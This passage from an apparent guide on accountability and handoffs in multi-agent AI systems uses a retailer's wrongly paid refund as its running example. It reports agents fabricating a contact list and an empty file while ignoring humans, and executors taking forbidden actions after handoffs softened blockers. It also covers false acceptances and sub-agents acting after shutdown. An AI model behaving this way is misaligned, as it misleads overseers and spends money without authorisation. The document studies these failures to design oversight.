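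All this checking takes time. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, suggest giving agents standing permissions for routine work that is easy to undo, and short-lived permissions, with human approval where appropriate, for high-stakes work. A £400 refund falls between the two. An automatic check of the courier's record seems proportionate for every refund, and a person could look at the few that fail it.

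### Sub-agents that outlive their parent

Shutdown signals and time limits can stop sub-agents that a supervising agent leaves running, but the sub-agents' permissions are a separate problem. Suppose the refund agent starts a sub-agent to chase late payments. On Friday, the head of customer service shuts down the refund agent. The sub-agent misses the signal because it is waiting for the bank's system to reopen. On Monday, it resumes with a token that is still valid and requests another payment.

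South calls revocation, the cancelling of permissions already granted, a largely unsolved problem. It is hardest with tokens that agents can narrow and pass on by themselves, because no central server tracks them all. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets systems notify each other of a cancellation almost immediately, but only if every system involved supports it. South therefore also suggests tokens that work a fixed number of times. If the sub-agent's token allows only one payment, the retailer can lose no more than that payment.

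A sub-agent may also work for more than one parent. The one chasing late payments might serve both the refund agent and a supplier payments agent, so revoking all its authority would leave suppliers unpaid. Zhou and Zhang's VERA system handles this by tracing every route by which an agent has received authority. The agent stays accessible as long as one independent route remains valid.

Cancelling a permission can't undo what has already happened. If the sub-agent sent a request to the bank just before the shutdown and got no reply, cancelling its permission stops it from trying again, but the £400 may already have been paid. Somebody has to ask the bank. Until the bank answers, Zhou and Zhang would have the system keep the £400 reserved, because the retailer may already have spent it.

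South treats deleting a retired agent's identity as a separate step from revocation, because the agent may still appear on lists of trusted software after its tokens stop working.

### How far the standards have come

Most of what a single company needs to trace an agent's action back to its owner already exists. South judged in October 2025 that current standards work well when agents use tools inside one organisation while their user is present. They may fall short when an agent crosses into another organisation, runs for hours after the user has left, or acts for several people at once. The link between the refund agent and the payment agent is inside one organisation, but the refund runs for days without anyone watching, so the standards may still fall short.

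In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) with three lines of work: voluntary guidelines to support industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research that includes agent identity. The same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST project to show how existing standards such as OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM could apply to agents.

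This work was still at an early stage. In their draft, they asked the public whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a task, how an agent could prove its authority for a particular action, and how to tie its actions back to a human's authorisation. The project would produce a voluntary practice guide for companies, with worked examples. It would at first exclude agents from untrusted outside sources, so it would help with the retailer's own two agents before it helped with an agent that a customer sends.

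According to Zhou and Zhang, by November 2026 the common protocols for connecting agents to tools and to each other had standardised how the two ends identify themselves and broad categories of permission. Finer controls, such as a token for a single operation, came from separate research systems. A retailer that wants the whole chain today has to assemble some of it itself.

Payments have moved faster. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, uses signed "mandates" to record what a user has told an agent to buy and which purchase the user approved. Tomašev and colleagues value these mandates because they limit losses and show who intended what. The camera refund needed money to be held until a condition was met, and they note that AP2 has no built-in way to do this.

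When an action crosses between companies, their records may be hard to match. The retailer can trace the refund to the edge of its own systems, but the courier's agent logs its actions under different names and in a different format. Reid and colleagues propose a shared identity system and a shared log in which each company signs the entries for its own agents. The courier's signature wouldn't prove that the driver went to the house, but it would put the courier on record as saying so.

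### Responsibility along a chain of delegates

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by three researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes how responsibility should pass from one agent to the next, which is a more ambitious aim than tracing permissions. The paper reports no experiments.

Suppose agent A gives a task to agent B, which gives part of it to agent C. A has an agreement with B but not with C, so it can't check C's work directly. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B check C's work and send A a signed statement of the result. A then checks B's own work and confirms that B verified C's. If C's mistake causes A a loss, A holds B liable, and B tries to recover the cost from C. Each agent is responsible for the whole task it accepted, including any part it delegated.

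Building contracts often work this way, which spares the customer from having to investigate a plumber she never hired. But the arrangement requires a person or company to be responsible for each agent. An agent has no money of its own, so "B is liable" has to mean that B's deployer is liable. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents put up a financial stake before starting a task, but that money also belongs to a person or company. Inside the retailer, customer service and finance have no contract to enforce, and fining one department to compensate the other would leave the retailer no better off. The retailer therefore has to use its table of owners to assign responsibility, as firms do with contracts.

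Signed statements have a weakness too. Even if the refund agent had truthfully signed "collection booked" and the payment agent had verified the signature, the payment would still have been wrong.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme works less well as chains get longer. A person who asks an assistant to arrange something can't be expected to audit an agent five steps away. Each agent in between may also carry out any request that breaks no explicit rule, so a small misunderstanding can pass down the whole chain. They propose a "liability firebreak", a point fixed in advance at which an agent must either take full responsibility for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and get new authority from the human principal. Irreversible actions would need stricter firebreaks.

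The retailer could put a firebreak just before the money leaves. A payment request that doesn't show whether the goods have come back would stop there, and the head of customer service would have to approve it unless the head of payments chose to accept the risk. This would have caught the camera refund. But stopping every refund would put the retailer back to 50 hours of checking a day, so the firebreak makes sense only for requests that the automatic check can't clear. It is the most useful idea in the proposal because it forces someone to accept responsibility before the harm instead of arguing about it afterwards.

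### Finding the step that went wrong

With the chain in place, the accountant can trace the payment to the head of customer service in a few minutes. She then has to find out what went wrong, which is a harder search if the failure involved dozens of messages between several agents.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the best-known early test of whether AI can trace a failure to the agent and step that caused it. The benchmark contains logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the decisive error in each log, meaning the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned failure into success. Even they found this hard, and they settled uncertain cases by discussion. Language models then tried to identify the same step and the agent responsible for it.

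The best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing. Giving a model the whole log at once worked better for naming the agent, while having it go through the log one step at a time worked better for locating the error.

Later in 2025, *AgenTracer* tried to improve on this with replay. It corrected one step in a failed task, ran the rest again and checked whether the failure disappeared. It also planted errors in successful tasks, so that the faulty step was known in advance. A small model trained on these examples beat much larger ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, by up to 18% on Who&When. All of these scores come from models that are now old, and current ones would very probably do better.

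Reid and colleagues suggest that better record-keeping can solve the problem of identifying the decisive step. The benchmark casts some doubt on this, since its models had the logs and still mostly missed the step. A company should treat a model's answer as a lead to follow up. The head of customer service could test hers by replaying the camera refund in a test system with the rule about collection added to the message. If the payment agent then waits, she has probably found the cause. She should run the test several times, because agents can act differently from one run to the next.

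### When no step is at fault

Reid and colleagues use the term diffuse causation for harms that emerge from many reasonable actions and have no decisive step to find.

In mid-2025, four agents in an experiment called the AI Village were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. o3 asked Claude Sonnet to find the list, but Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a plausible name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and all four spent four days searching for it while humans repeatedly told them there was no such list. An investigator could blame the invention, the empty file or the agents' failure to listen to the humans. A benchmark would probably mark the invention as the error because it came first, but the invention would have done little harm if Claude Sonnet had reported that it couldn't find the list.

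A clearer example at the retailer would involve only sensible rules. Suppose the refund agent accepts claims under £50 without a photograph, because asking for one annoys customers. The payment agent pays refunds under £50 without waiting for collection, because the sums are small. The courier's agent skips pickups worth less than £50 when the van is full, to save fuel. A manager could defend each of these rules, but together they mean that a customer who reports a fault in a £45 kettle may well get the money and keep the kettle, and claims multiply as other customers find out.

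Correcting any one of the three rules would reduce the losses. The definition in Who&When would pick out the refund agent's decision only because it came first. A perfect log would show three agents following their instructions, and a perfect chain of permissions would lead to three managers who had each acted reasonably.

Reid and colleagues conclude that only the participating agents as a group caused such a harm, which gives nobody a reason to act. The retailer therefore has to assign ownership to a role beforehand. In this case, that role is the operations director, who can require a photograph, delay the payments or renegotiate the courier's rule without first proving whose fault it was.

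## Passing work on without losing its conditions

The retailer lost £400 because the refund agent's message left out the rule about waiting for the courier. Including the rule would have prevented the loss. Good records would let an accountant find the message five weeks later, after the money was gone.

Failures of this kind are common. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from miscoordination between agents. Agents withheld information, didn't ask when something was unclear, drifted from the task or acted against their stated reasoning. The study drew on 1,642 annotated runs across seven software frameworks, according to *ToMAS* (2026), a later benchmark. Those systems are now old, so the share may well be different in a company's systems today.

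Further conversation between agents doesn't reliably correct an early mistake. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,211 debates in which a group of agents settled on a wrong answer. In 95% of them, the agents failed to recover from an error, for example by ignoring a correction. An error didn't always lead to a wrong answer, since 91% of a sample of 500 successful debates also contained at least one. The agents were debating exam questions rather than passing on a refund, and most of the models were small, but the finding is a reason to get the first message right.

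Reid and colleagues use an invented travel booking to illustrate one remedy, which is to pass requests on in a form instead of plain text. A contractor tells the company's chatbot that he needs to fly to Sydney for a conference and stay two nights near the venue. The chatbot forwards an accurate plain-text summary to a booking agent. The summary doesn't mention the departure city or ticket class, so the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually true. It books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had filled in a form, those two fields would have been empty, and the booking agent would have stopped to ask.

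Reid and colleagues call structured handoffs one of the most valuable technical investments a company can make in its agents. Their example shows why, but an empty field alerts people to missing information only if someone thought to put that field on the form. In the refund case, finance needed to know that the camera was still at the customer's house. It also needed to know that this meant it must not pay the refund, which is a harder problem than supplying the missing fact.

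### From "must" to "maybe"

A blocker is an unmet condition that forbids an action until somebody resolves it. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to blockers when agents pass work on. In one of their examples, an agent has to send a summary to an outside supplier before a deadline, but the security team hasn't approved it. The handoff describes the missing approval as a formality that shouldn't delay the work. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and sends the summary anyway.

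Each run had three stages. A reviewer with access to all the facts identified the blocker, and a model then wrote a handoff. An executor, which saw the handoff but not the full policy, then chose from a list of possible actions, some of them forbidden. The main set contained 1,296 runs with six model configurations. The reviewer identified the blocker correctly in every run, so any loss happened after the first stage.

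Sun and colleagues counted a blocker as weakened if the handoff turned it into a caveat, put it off or dropped a necessary part of it.

| What the handoff did with the blocker | Runs | Blockers weakened | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated it directly | 336 | 0% | 0% |
| Left the approval for the next agent to sort out | 120 | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Cited a similar case from the past | 120 | 38.3% | 24.2% |
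| Summarised it repeatedly | 72 | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Surrounded it with repeated assurances of low risk | 72 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 72 | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Summarised it in a format that kept its parts separate | 72 | 27.8% | 0% |

Leaving the approval to the next agent was the most dangerous approach. The refund agent would do this by writing "finance to confirm collection if needed". Each department could then believe the other was responsible for checking, and "if needed" would let the payment agent decide that no check was necessary.

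Repeated summarising weakened almost every blocker but led to about half as many forbidden actions, possibly because a summary that loses the blocker also loses some of the pressure to go ahead, whereas a deferred approval reads like permission. The experiment can't confirm this. Also, one model wrote the whole sequence of summaries in a single response, so they didn't pass through a real chain of agents.

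In a separate test with 48 runs per version, a light summary weakened a quarter of the blockers and caused no forbidden actions. An ordinary two-step handoff weakened all of them, and the executor then took a forbidden action 54% of the time. A company that watches only for bad outcomes would therefore miss blockers that had been weakened but had not yet led to a forbidden action.

The high rates of forbidden action depend on how Sun and colleagues instructed the executor. They told it to trust the handoff, obey explicit blockers and not treat caveats as obstacles. Once a blocker had become a caveat, an executor that went ahead was following its instructions. The instruction to obey explicit blockers also nearly guaranteed the perfect score for direct statements. The tasks were synthetic, with fixed permissions and a short list of actions, so 60.8% is not an estimate of how often agents break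 rules at work. It does describe a receiver that trusts the handoff, as the retailer's payment agent did.

Results varied widely by model. DeepSeek's V4 Pro took a forbidden action in 43% of its runs without extended reasoning and in 58% with it. GPT-5.4-mini took no forbidden actions, although it weakened 23% of the blockers. Stronger models have come out since and may well do better.

### Putting the condition back

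Sun and colleagues then took 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, and tried repairing them. They described each blocker in four parts, which are easy to fill in for the camera:

- Stop status: do not pay yet.
- Prerequisite: the courier has collected the camera.
- Responsible authority: the head of customer service can waive the rule.
- Fallback: hold the £400 and tell the customer why.

They restored all four parts, or all but one, and ran each version through two executors.

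| Parts restored | Executor recognised the blocker | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four | 99.2% | 0% |
| All but the stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| All but the prerequisite | 90.6% | 0% |
| All but the authority | 92.2% | 0% |
| All but the fallback | 91.4% | 0% |

Most of the improvement came from the stop status. In another test, adding it alone cut forbidden actions from 81% to zero, while adding the prerequisite alone left them at 73%. An agent told only that the camera is still at the customer's house may not treat that as a reason to wait.

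Leaving out the authority made no difference to what the executor did next, but the test ended with that first choice, so the result is a poor reason to drop the authority from the message. If the payment agent holds the £400 and the customer then shows that she returned the camera to a shop, somebody has to release the money. If the message doesn't name that person, the payment agent might hold the money indefinitely or ask someone who has no authority to release it.

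Sun and colleagues also left the damaged handoffs as they were and told the executor to check for authorisation before acting. This cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, and a stricter instruction cut them to zero. The retailer's permission check just before payment works similarly and is more dependable than an instruction because ordinary software enforces it. But 95% of the handoffs were still damaged. At the retailer, an employee might read the same message a day later and tell the customer that her money is on its way. The retailer should therefore check before paying and also repair the message.

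### How much of the history to pass on

The refund agent could send its entire history instead of a summary. Several studies from 2026 compare this with shorter handoffs. They mostly measure how well a second agent finishes the first one's work, so they are weaker evidence about whether handoffs preserve blockers.

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted a coding agent partway through 75 software repairs and had another agent take over. Some successors received only the half-changed code. Others also received the first agent's complete log, a free-form summary, or structured notes with fields such as changed files, test results and remaining doubts. The study ran 2,172 takeovers.

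Any of the three kinds of context spared the successor a lot of rediscovery. When a Qwen model took over, the median number of events (actions and their results) fell from 99 with the code alone to 41 with the log, 53 with the summary and 55 with the structured notes. The share of tasks solved rose less, from 46.4% to between 50.8% and 52.5%. The pattern was similar with two other successors. Structured notes were no better than free-form summaries at saving effort.

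KC and Budathoki told the coding agents to treat the handoff as historical evidence and verify it, which they could do by reading the code and running the tests. The payment agent can't check its handoff this way because it can't see customer service's refund policy. A vague message that would delay a coding agent can therefore result in the retailer losing a camera.

*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) found that structured handoffs did better. In its 739 invented tasks, GPT-5.4 continued a conversation, a set of customer orders or a report on unfinished file work.

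| What GPT-5.4 received | Tasks in which it met every requirement |
|---|---|
| Full history | 57.9% |
| Structured state | 52.1% |
| Most recent messages only | 44.7% |
| Prose summary | 42.8% |

The last three were matched in length, which meant cutting some summaries short. On the 429 conversation and order tasks with uncut summaries, structured state still scored about three points higher on average.

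That advantage is not very robust. Structured state produced a higher share of fully correct tasks than recent messages for all six models in the comparison. But when Li, Maeda and colleagues also required the receiver to report the order's status correctly, structured state did worse than recent messages for five of the six, although only one of those differences was statistically clear.

Even with the full history, GPT-5.4 met every requirement in only 58% of tasks. When the researchers gave it the correct current state directly, that rose to 85.3%. A receiver who gets only the history has to work out where things stand now. Whoever hands off a refund should therefore state its current state and not rely on the receiver to reconstruct it.

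An agent may repeat finished work even when the handoff says it is done. In 19 of the order tasks, the handoff clearly recorded that an address update was finished. Six models made 114 attempts at these tasks, and two of the models repeated the update, both on the same task. Repeating an address change is harmless, but repeating a refund costs £400. Two cases are too few to estimate how often refunds would be repeated, but they show that the payment system has to block duplicates itself.

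Sending the full history can also pass on bad ideas. *AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared placing the history in the receiver's prompt with leaving it in a log file that the receiver could search. When a cheap model handed work to a stronger one, the log file usually did as well or better and cost less. In one such pairing, the success rate rose from 37% to 50% and the cost per task fell from $5.76 to $2.52. The paper suggests that seeing all of a predecessor's reasoning can bias the receiver towards the predecessor's mistaken assumptions. When a strong model handed work to a cheap one, putting the history in the prompt was often better.

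No format was best in every case, so the retailer should test formats with its own pair of agents. A sensible one to try first is a short statement of the current position, with a link to the full log in case the receiving agent needs more detail.

### Handing work to a person

Sometimes the receiver is an employee. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) describes how three commercial products pass a customer's case from an AI agent to a human. Microsoft Copilot Studio sends the conversation history and relevant data, Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole email thread. None of them tests whether the employee has understood the context it passes on. An employee could open the case and miss the condition, much as doctors in Houston opened alerts and didn't follow them up.

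Zhu and colleagues propose testing the receiver before relying on a handover, by having it explain what the job covers, apply the information and identify what remains unresolved. They haven't tried this in practice, and they warn that a correct read-back doesn't prove full understanding. The retailer could ask its employee, "What has to happen before we pay?", but only for large refunds, because asking a thousand times a day would teach people to click through the question.

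Another experiment, described in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026), looked at how to write the handover. Thirteen students played a game loosely modelled on a hospital ward, in which they fetched medicines and carried messages. After ten minutes they stopped and wrote a report for a successor. The game also kept a log. The researchers' software extracted facts from the reports and the log, marked conflicts and removed anything out of date. A language model then wrote a new report from the result.

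With a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, this structured process produced much less misinformation than directly giving the model both sources and asking for a report. The median loss from acting on false statements was about 46 units, compared with 180 for the direct method. With the newer GPT-5.6-terra, the advantage disappeared, and the direct method did slightly better overall. Nobody took over the game from these reports, so the scores are only estimates of how useful the reports would have been.

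This result weakens one argument for structure, because a strong model may not need help to write an accurate report. The retailer has another reason to want structure: a payment system can hold a payment while a field is set to "not collected", which it can't do reliably from a paragraph.

The students' own reports also contained information that wasn't in any log. About 35% of their clauses gave advice, warnings or strategy, such as which rooms to check first. A handoff record with only fixed fields would lose this.

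*Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) tests a monitor that can hand failing tasks to people, along with a history and a summary, but the prototype tells us almost nothing about real handoffs. Tasks succeeded 83.6% of the time with the monitor and 75.8% without it. But the monitor handed over only three of 517 runs, and one of those succeeded, so handoffs can't explain the difference. The runs without the monitor also took an average of ten microseconds, far too little time for a language model to answer.

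### A handoff record for the camera

A handoff record is a structured message that passes with the work and states the task, its open conditions and its owner. The record for the camera could look like this.

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Refund £400 to the card used for the order | Refund agent |
| Reason | Customer reports a faulty lens | Refund agent |
| Done so far | Claim approved; collection booked for Thursday, with the courier's reference; no money sent | Order, courier and payment systems |
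| Stop status | Do not pay yet | Refund policy |
| Prerequisite | Courier's record shows that it has the camera | Refund policy |
| Authority | Head of customer service, or the returns manager in her absence, can waive the prerequisite | Table of owners |
| Fallback | Hold the £400 and tell the customer that payment follows collection | Refund policy |
| Owner now | Head of customer service | Table of owners |
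| Owner after acceptance | Head of payments, for sending the money | Table of owners |
| Reply by | One hour after sending | Messaging system |
| Other blockers | None found | Refund agent |
| Notes | Customer works on weekdays | Refund agent |

The refund agent writes only four of the twelve entries. Software copies the four parts of the blocker from the retailer's policy and its table of owners, so no model can reword "do not pay yet" as "collection is in progress". This design follows from the experiment by Sun and colleagues, in which the trouble began when a model rewrote the blocker. If the work later passes to a third agent, the software should copy the same entries again, not a summary.

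The "done so far" entries come from the systems that did the work. "Collection booked" was true, but it misled finance because it sounded like progress towards a payment. If the entry includes the courier's reference, the payment agent can use it to check whether the collection has happened.

Some refunds don't require a collection. If a parcel never arrived, the customer has nothing to send back, so the prerequisite field should contain "none, parcel lost" with a link to the courier's report. The field should never be blank, because a blank could mean either that no condition applies or that nobody checked.

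The notes field is for anything the designers didn't expect. Here it might have prevented the failed collection, when the driver came on a Thursday while the customer was at work. The refund agent should send that note to the courier as well as to finance.

A note can also describe something that ought to stop the work. Suppose the customer mentions that the camera's battery has swollen, which could make it unsafe to carry in an ordinary van. The refund policy has no rule for this, so the refund agent needs a way to add its own blocker in the "other blockers" field. The blocker stops the handoff until a person has looked at it. Agents should be able to add blockers but not remove them.

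### Who owns the work in between

Even with a perfect record, there is a period after customer service sends the work and before finance accepts it. The simplest rule is that the sender owns the work until the receiver accepts it, so the work always has exactly one owner.

"Sender" and "receiver" here mean the people accountable for each side. The payment agent can accept a refund request on behalf of the head of payments, who has agreed in advance which kinds of request it may accept. A delivery receipt doesn't count as acceptance.

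The rule also needs to make clear which responsibilities transfer. The head of payments becomes responsible for sending £400 to the right card once the condition is met. The head of customer service still decides whether payment is due, so only she or her deputy can waive the condition.

None of the experiments above tests this rule, so the case for it is practical. It gives the sender a reason to write a record that the receiver will accept, and lets the receiver object before becoming responsible for the problem.

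#### A refusal

Suppose the courier's reference is missing from the record. The payment agent can't check for a collection, so it refuses the work and names the missing entry. The head of customer service still owns the refund. The refund agent finds the reference, adds it and offers the work again.

The retailer should allow only one corrected offer before the case goes to the returns manager. An agent that can keep trying may find wording that gets through without fixing the problem. Tibebu and Shemtaga advise against this kind of feedback loop.

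Refusing work is also an easy way for finance to protect itself. If the payment agent started refusing a tenth of all requests, customer service would have 100 stuck refunds a day, while finance would have no mistakes on its record. The operations director should see how many requests the agent refuses and why.

#### A timeout

On another Friday, the payment agent stops working at half past four. The refund agent asks it to take over a refund at ten to five and gets no answer within the hour. Silence doesn't transfer ownership, so the refund still belongs to the head of customer service.

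The refund agent should first withdraw its offer. Otherwise the payment agent might accept it on Monday, after an employee has paid the customer by hand. Acceptance and withdrawal must both change the same entry in one shared system, so that whichever comes first prevents the other. The refund agent then checks the payment system to see whether any money has moved.

After that, somebody has to decide what to do about a customer who is waiting for her money. That decision needs a deadline and a responsible person too.

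#### A false acceptance

A false acceptance is the most dangerous of the three cases because it looks like success. The payment agent replies, "Accepted, will pay after collection", and then either pays at once or does nothing. By then, customer service has stopped watching the refund because it now belongs to finance.

The retailer could therefore treat the work as accepted only when the payment system showed £400 on hold for that order, with the collection condition attached. The payment system would release the money when the courier's record showed a collection. If the agent replied "accepted" but no hold appeared, the work would still belong to customer service and the timeout would apply.

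The hold could also remain in place indefinitely. The retailer should set a deadline, perhaps ten days after acceptance, for paying or closing the refund. If neither happens by then, the system alerts the head of payments.

When something goes wrong, the record helps the departments settle who is responsible much faster. If it included the condition and finance paid early, the head of payments answers for the payment. If the condition was missing, the head of customer service answers for it, as she does for the camera.

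People can accept falsely too. An employee with 200 cases in a queue may click "accept" on all of them to clear the screen. A refusal button helps only if employees can use it without getting into trouble.

The courier's report of the failed collection is also a handoff, back to the retailer. It should go to the returns manager, and the courier should keep the job of arranging another visit until someone at the retailer accepts the report. The retailer can't impose this on another company by itself, but it can ask for it.

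### What structure costs

A structured handoff requires little text. In KC and Budathoki's experiment, the successor's first prompt had a median length of 10,000 characters with structured notes, 9,800 with a free summary, and 87,000 with the full log. The full log still reduced the total text the successor had to process, because the successor needed fewer steps to orient itself.

The larger drawback is the time people spend on the form. Somebody has to design it, agree it with both departments and change it whenever the refund policy changes. An outdated form is worse than a vague message in one respect, because software will enforce the old rule on every refund.

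Strict forms also stop some work that would have gone through safely. Suppose 20 of the retailer's 1,000 daily records lack something that the agents can't supply. At 15 minutes each, they would take an employee five hours a day, and 20 customers would wait longer for refunds, most of which would probably have been fine. If the same entry is often missing, the retailer should fix its source or ask whether the field needs to be required.

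Free text takes no design work, it can carry a condition nobody anticipated, and language models read it well. A good summary may be enough for a handoff between two coding agents that can both inspect the code, or for work that is easy to undo, such as drafting a reply that an employee will read before sending.

The evidence for structured summaries is strongest where a condition forbids an action. Summaries that kept the blocker's parts separate led to no forbidden actions in 72 runs, while repeated free-form summaries led to 23. The retailer should require fixed fields for anything that can stop a payment and let the refund agent write the rest in its own words. It could start with fields for the blocker's four parts and the two owners, and add another required field only when a real failure shows it is needed.

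## Escalating to a person in time

When finance's payment agent stopped responding that Friday, the head of customer service was still responsible for the refund but may well have gone home by ten to six. Escalation, which means referring a decision to a person with more authority or knowledge, helps only if that person can answer in time. The retailer therefore has to decide beforehand who the refund agent should contact on a Friday evening, how long it should wait, and what happens if nobody replies.

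### What an escalation rule contains

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes a design for keeping AI agents within set rules and gives an example from purchasing. When an agent tries to place an order of €50,000 or more, software suspends the order and asks a human to approve, refuse or change it. If the human doesn't reply within 600 seconds, the software refuses the order. If the human changes the order, the software checks the new version too, so a hurried correction can't break another rule.

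This rule has a trigger, a deadline and a default action if nobody answers in time. It is less clear about who has to answer, because Besanson sends the request to a group of procurement managers, and each of them could leave it to the others. It is safer to send each case to one named person and bring in a second only if the first misses the deadline.

For the retailer's refunds, the rule might look like this.

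| Part | Refund rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A request to waive the collection rule, a missing courier reference, a blocker that an agent added, no reply from finance within an hour, or a third failed attempt at the same step |
| Receiver | The one reviewer whom the rota assigns to the case |
| Deadline | One working hour |
| Next in line | The returns manager for another hour, then the head of customer service |
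| Default action | Hold the £400, keep the case open and tell the customer when to expect an answer |
| Power to stop or reverse | The reviewer can hold a refund, cancel a pending one or pause the refund agent; only the head of customer service or her deputy can waive the collection rule |

If nobody works on Friday evenings, the default action applies at once, and the customer hears on Friday that she will get an answer on Monday.

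Some of these triggers depend on the case and others on how the agent is behaving. Xu proposes calling a person when an agent repeats the same step about three times, runs unusually long, or reaches a task that needs fine judgment. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an automatic mode in which software blocks risky actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent stops and asks its user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If it is running without a user, the program ends.

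An agent can also ask for help unprompted. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments, so the retailer should welcome such questions but not rely on them.

### Before, during or after

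The retailer could have a person approve every refund, or only the risky ones. It could also let refunds go ahead but leave time to undo them, or check a sample of refunds after paying them.

To compare these, suppose the payment system doesn't yet check the courier's record, so five of the day's 1,000 refunds are wrong. A routine check takes three minutes and a suspicious case takes six. Reviewers catch three in four of the wrong refunds they look at. The risk trigger flags 50 refunds a day, including four of the five wrong ones.

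| Arrangement | Review time per day | Delay to customers | Wrong refunds paid per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before every refund | 50 hours | Hours for everyone, or days with a small team | 1.25 |
| Approval above a risk threshold | 5 hours | Up to a few hours for 50 customers, none for the rest | 2 |
| Three days in which to reverse | 30 minutes | Three days for everyone | 1.25 |
| A random sample of 50 afterwards | 2.5 hours | None | 5 |

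The figure for approving every refund is probably too optimistic, because few people read a thousand requests as carefully as they would read fifty. Sampling prevents none of the day's losses, and the sample contains a wrong refund only about once every four days. But sampling includes refunds that looked harmless, which a risk threshold never does, and one wrong refund can reveal a fault that affects many others.

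A reversal period works only if someone notices the mistake and acts on it before the period ends. The courier recorded the failed collection two days after the request, so a 24-hour period would have expired too soon. The 30-minute figure in the table is based on the assumption that the returns manager reads the courier's reports and cancels the matching payments.

Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is a better reversal period than any the retailer can have. The customer's volume disappears from view immediately, but Railway can still restore it. Money is hard to get back once it reaches a customer's card, so the retailer can create a reversal period only by delaying the payment.

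For actions that are cheap and easy to undo, such as rebooking a courier, it is enough for a person to review a sample afterwards. For costly actions that the retailer can undo, a period for reversing them works if mistakes show up quickly, and approval above a threshold works better if they don't. Irreversible actions need a check beforehand. When Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by its customers' agents, Claude judged that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude could see little of what happened after each action, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that many companies could have a person approve every irreversible action.

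The retailer can't, because it sends 1,000 payments a day. It also has to consider the size of the possible loss. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. Software always blocks some actions, always allows others and sends the rest to a person to decide. At the retailer, software could check the condition on every £400 refund, and a person could approve any refund of, say, £5,000 or more.

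In a task with many steps, the timing of the check also matters. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents and repair their mistakes, either at the end of the task or at intermediate points that a mathematical model chose. Intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them, because an unnoticed mistake can spoil every step after it. Checking every step is too much, though. In earlier interviews, one participant said that in that case "I'd rather do it myself". For a refund, the best place to check is just before payment, since the earlier steps, approving a claim and booking a courier, are easy to undo.

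### When stopping does the harm

Besanson wants the system to refuse by default when nobody can answer in time. If it went ahead instead, the human check would disappear whenever reviewers were busy. Refusing is right for a large purchase order and for the camera, because both can usually wait until morning.

Sometimes, though, the agent is asking for permission to prevent harm. Suppose the refund agent notices that eleven refunds in an hour have gone to the same new bank account, and asks whether to freeze payments to it. If nobody answers and the system refuses the request, payments to the account continue. The default should be to freeze them and call the next person. The retailer can avoid choosing the wrong default by writing its defaults as outcomes, such as "the money stays with us", instead of "approve" or "refuse".

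Stopping halfway can also do damage. An agent that moves customer records between systems may have deleted some from the old system but not yet written them to the new one. It needs to finish the current batch or restore it before it stops.

Even a sensible pause becomes harmful if it lasts too long. The night doctor is right to hold the gentamicin while he rings the kidney specialist, but if nobody rings back, the girl's infection goes untreated. A customer whose £400 is on hold may need it for the rent. Any hold therefore needs its own deadline, after which someone more senior has to decide.

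When both stopping and continuing could do harm, the agent should default to the option whose harm is easier to repair. If neither option is tolerable, the agent shouldn't do that work when nobody is on duty.

### Twenty cases too many

Besanson's deadline depends on somebody being free to answer. Suppose the retailer has three reviewers who can each spend six hours a day on escalated refunds. At six minutes a case, they can review 180 cases a day.

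A rule that escalates 5% of the 1,000 daily requests produces 50 cases, or 5 hours of work. A more cautious rule that escalates 20% produces 200 cases, or 20 hours of work, and adds 20 cases to the backlog every day.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) calculates each day's closing backlog as the previous backlog plus new work minus the team's capacity, with a minimum of zero. Under the 20% rule, the backlog is 2 hours of work after one day, 4 after two and 10 after five, when 100 customers are waiting. After nine days it reaches 180 cases, so a newly escalated refund waits a full working day before anyone opens it. The team clears 30 cases an hour, so new cases start missing the one-hour deadline about halfway through the second day, when the backlog passes 30.

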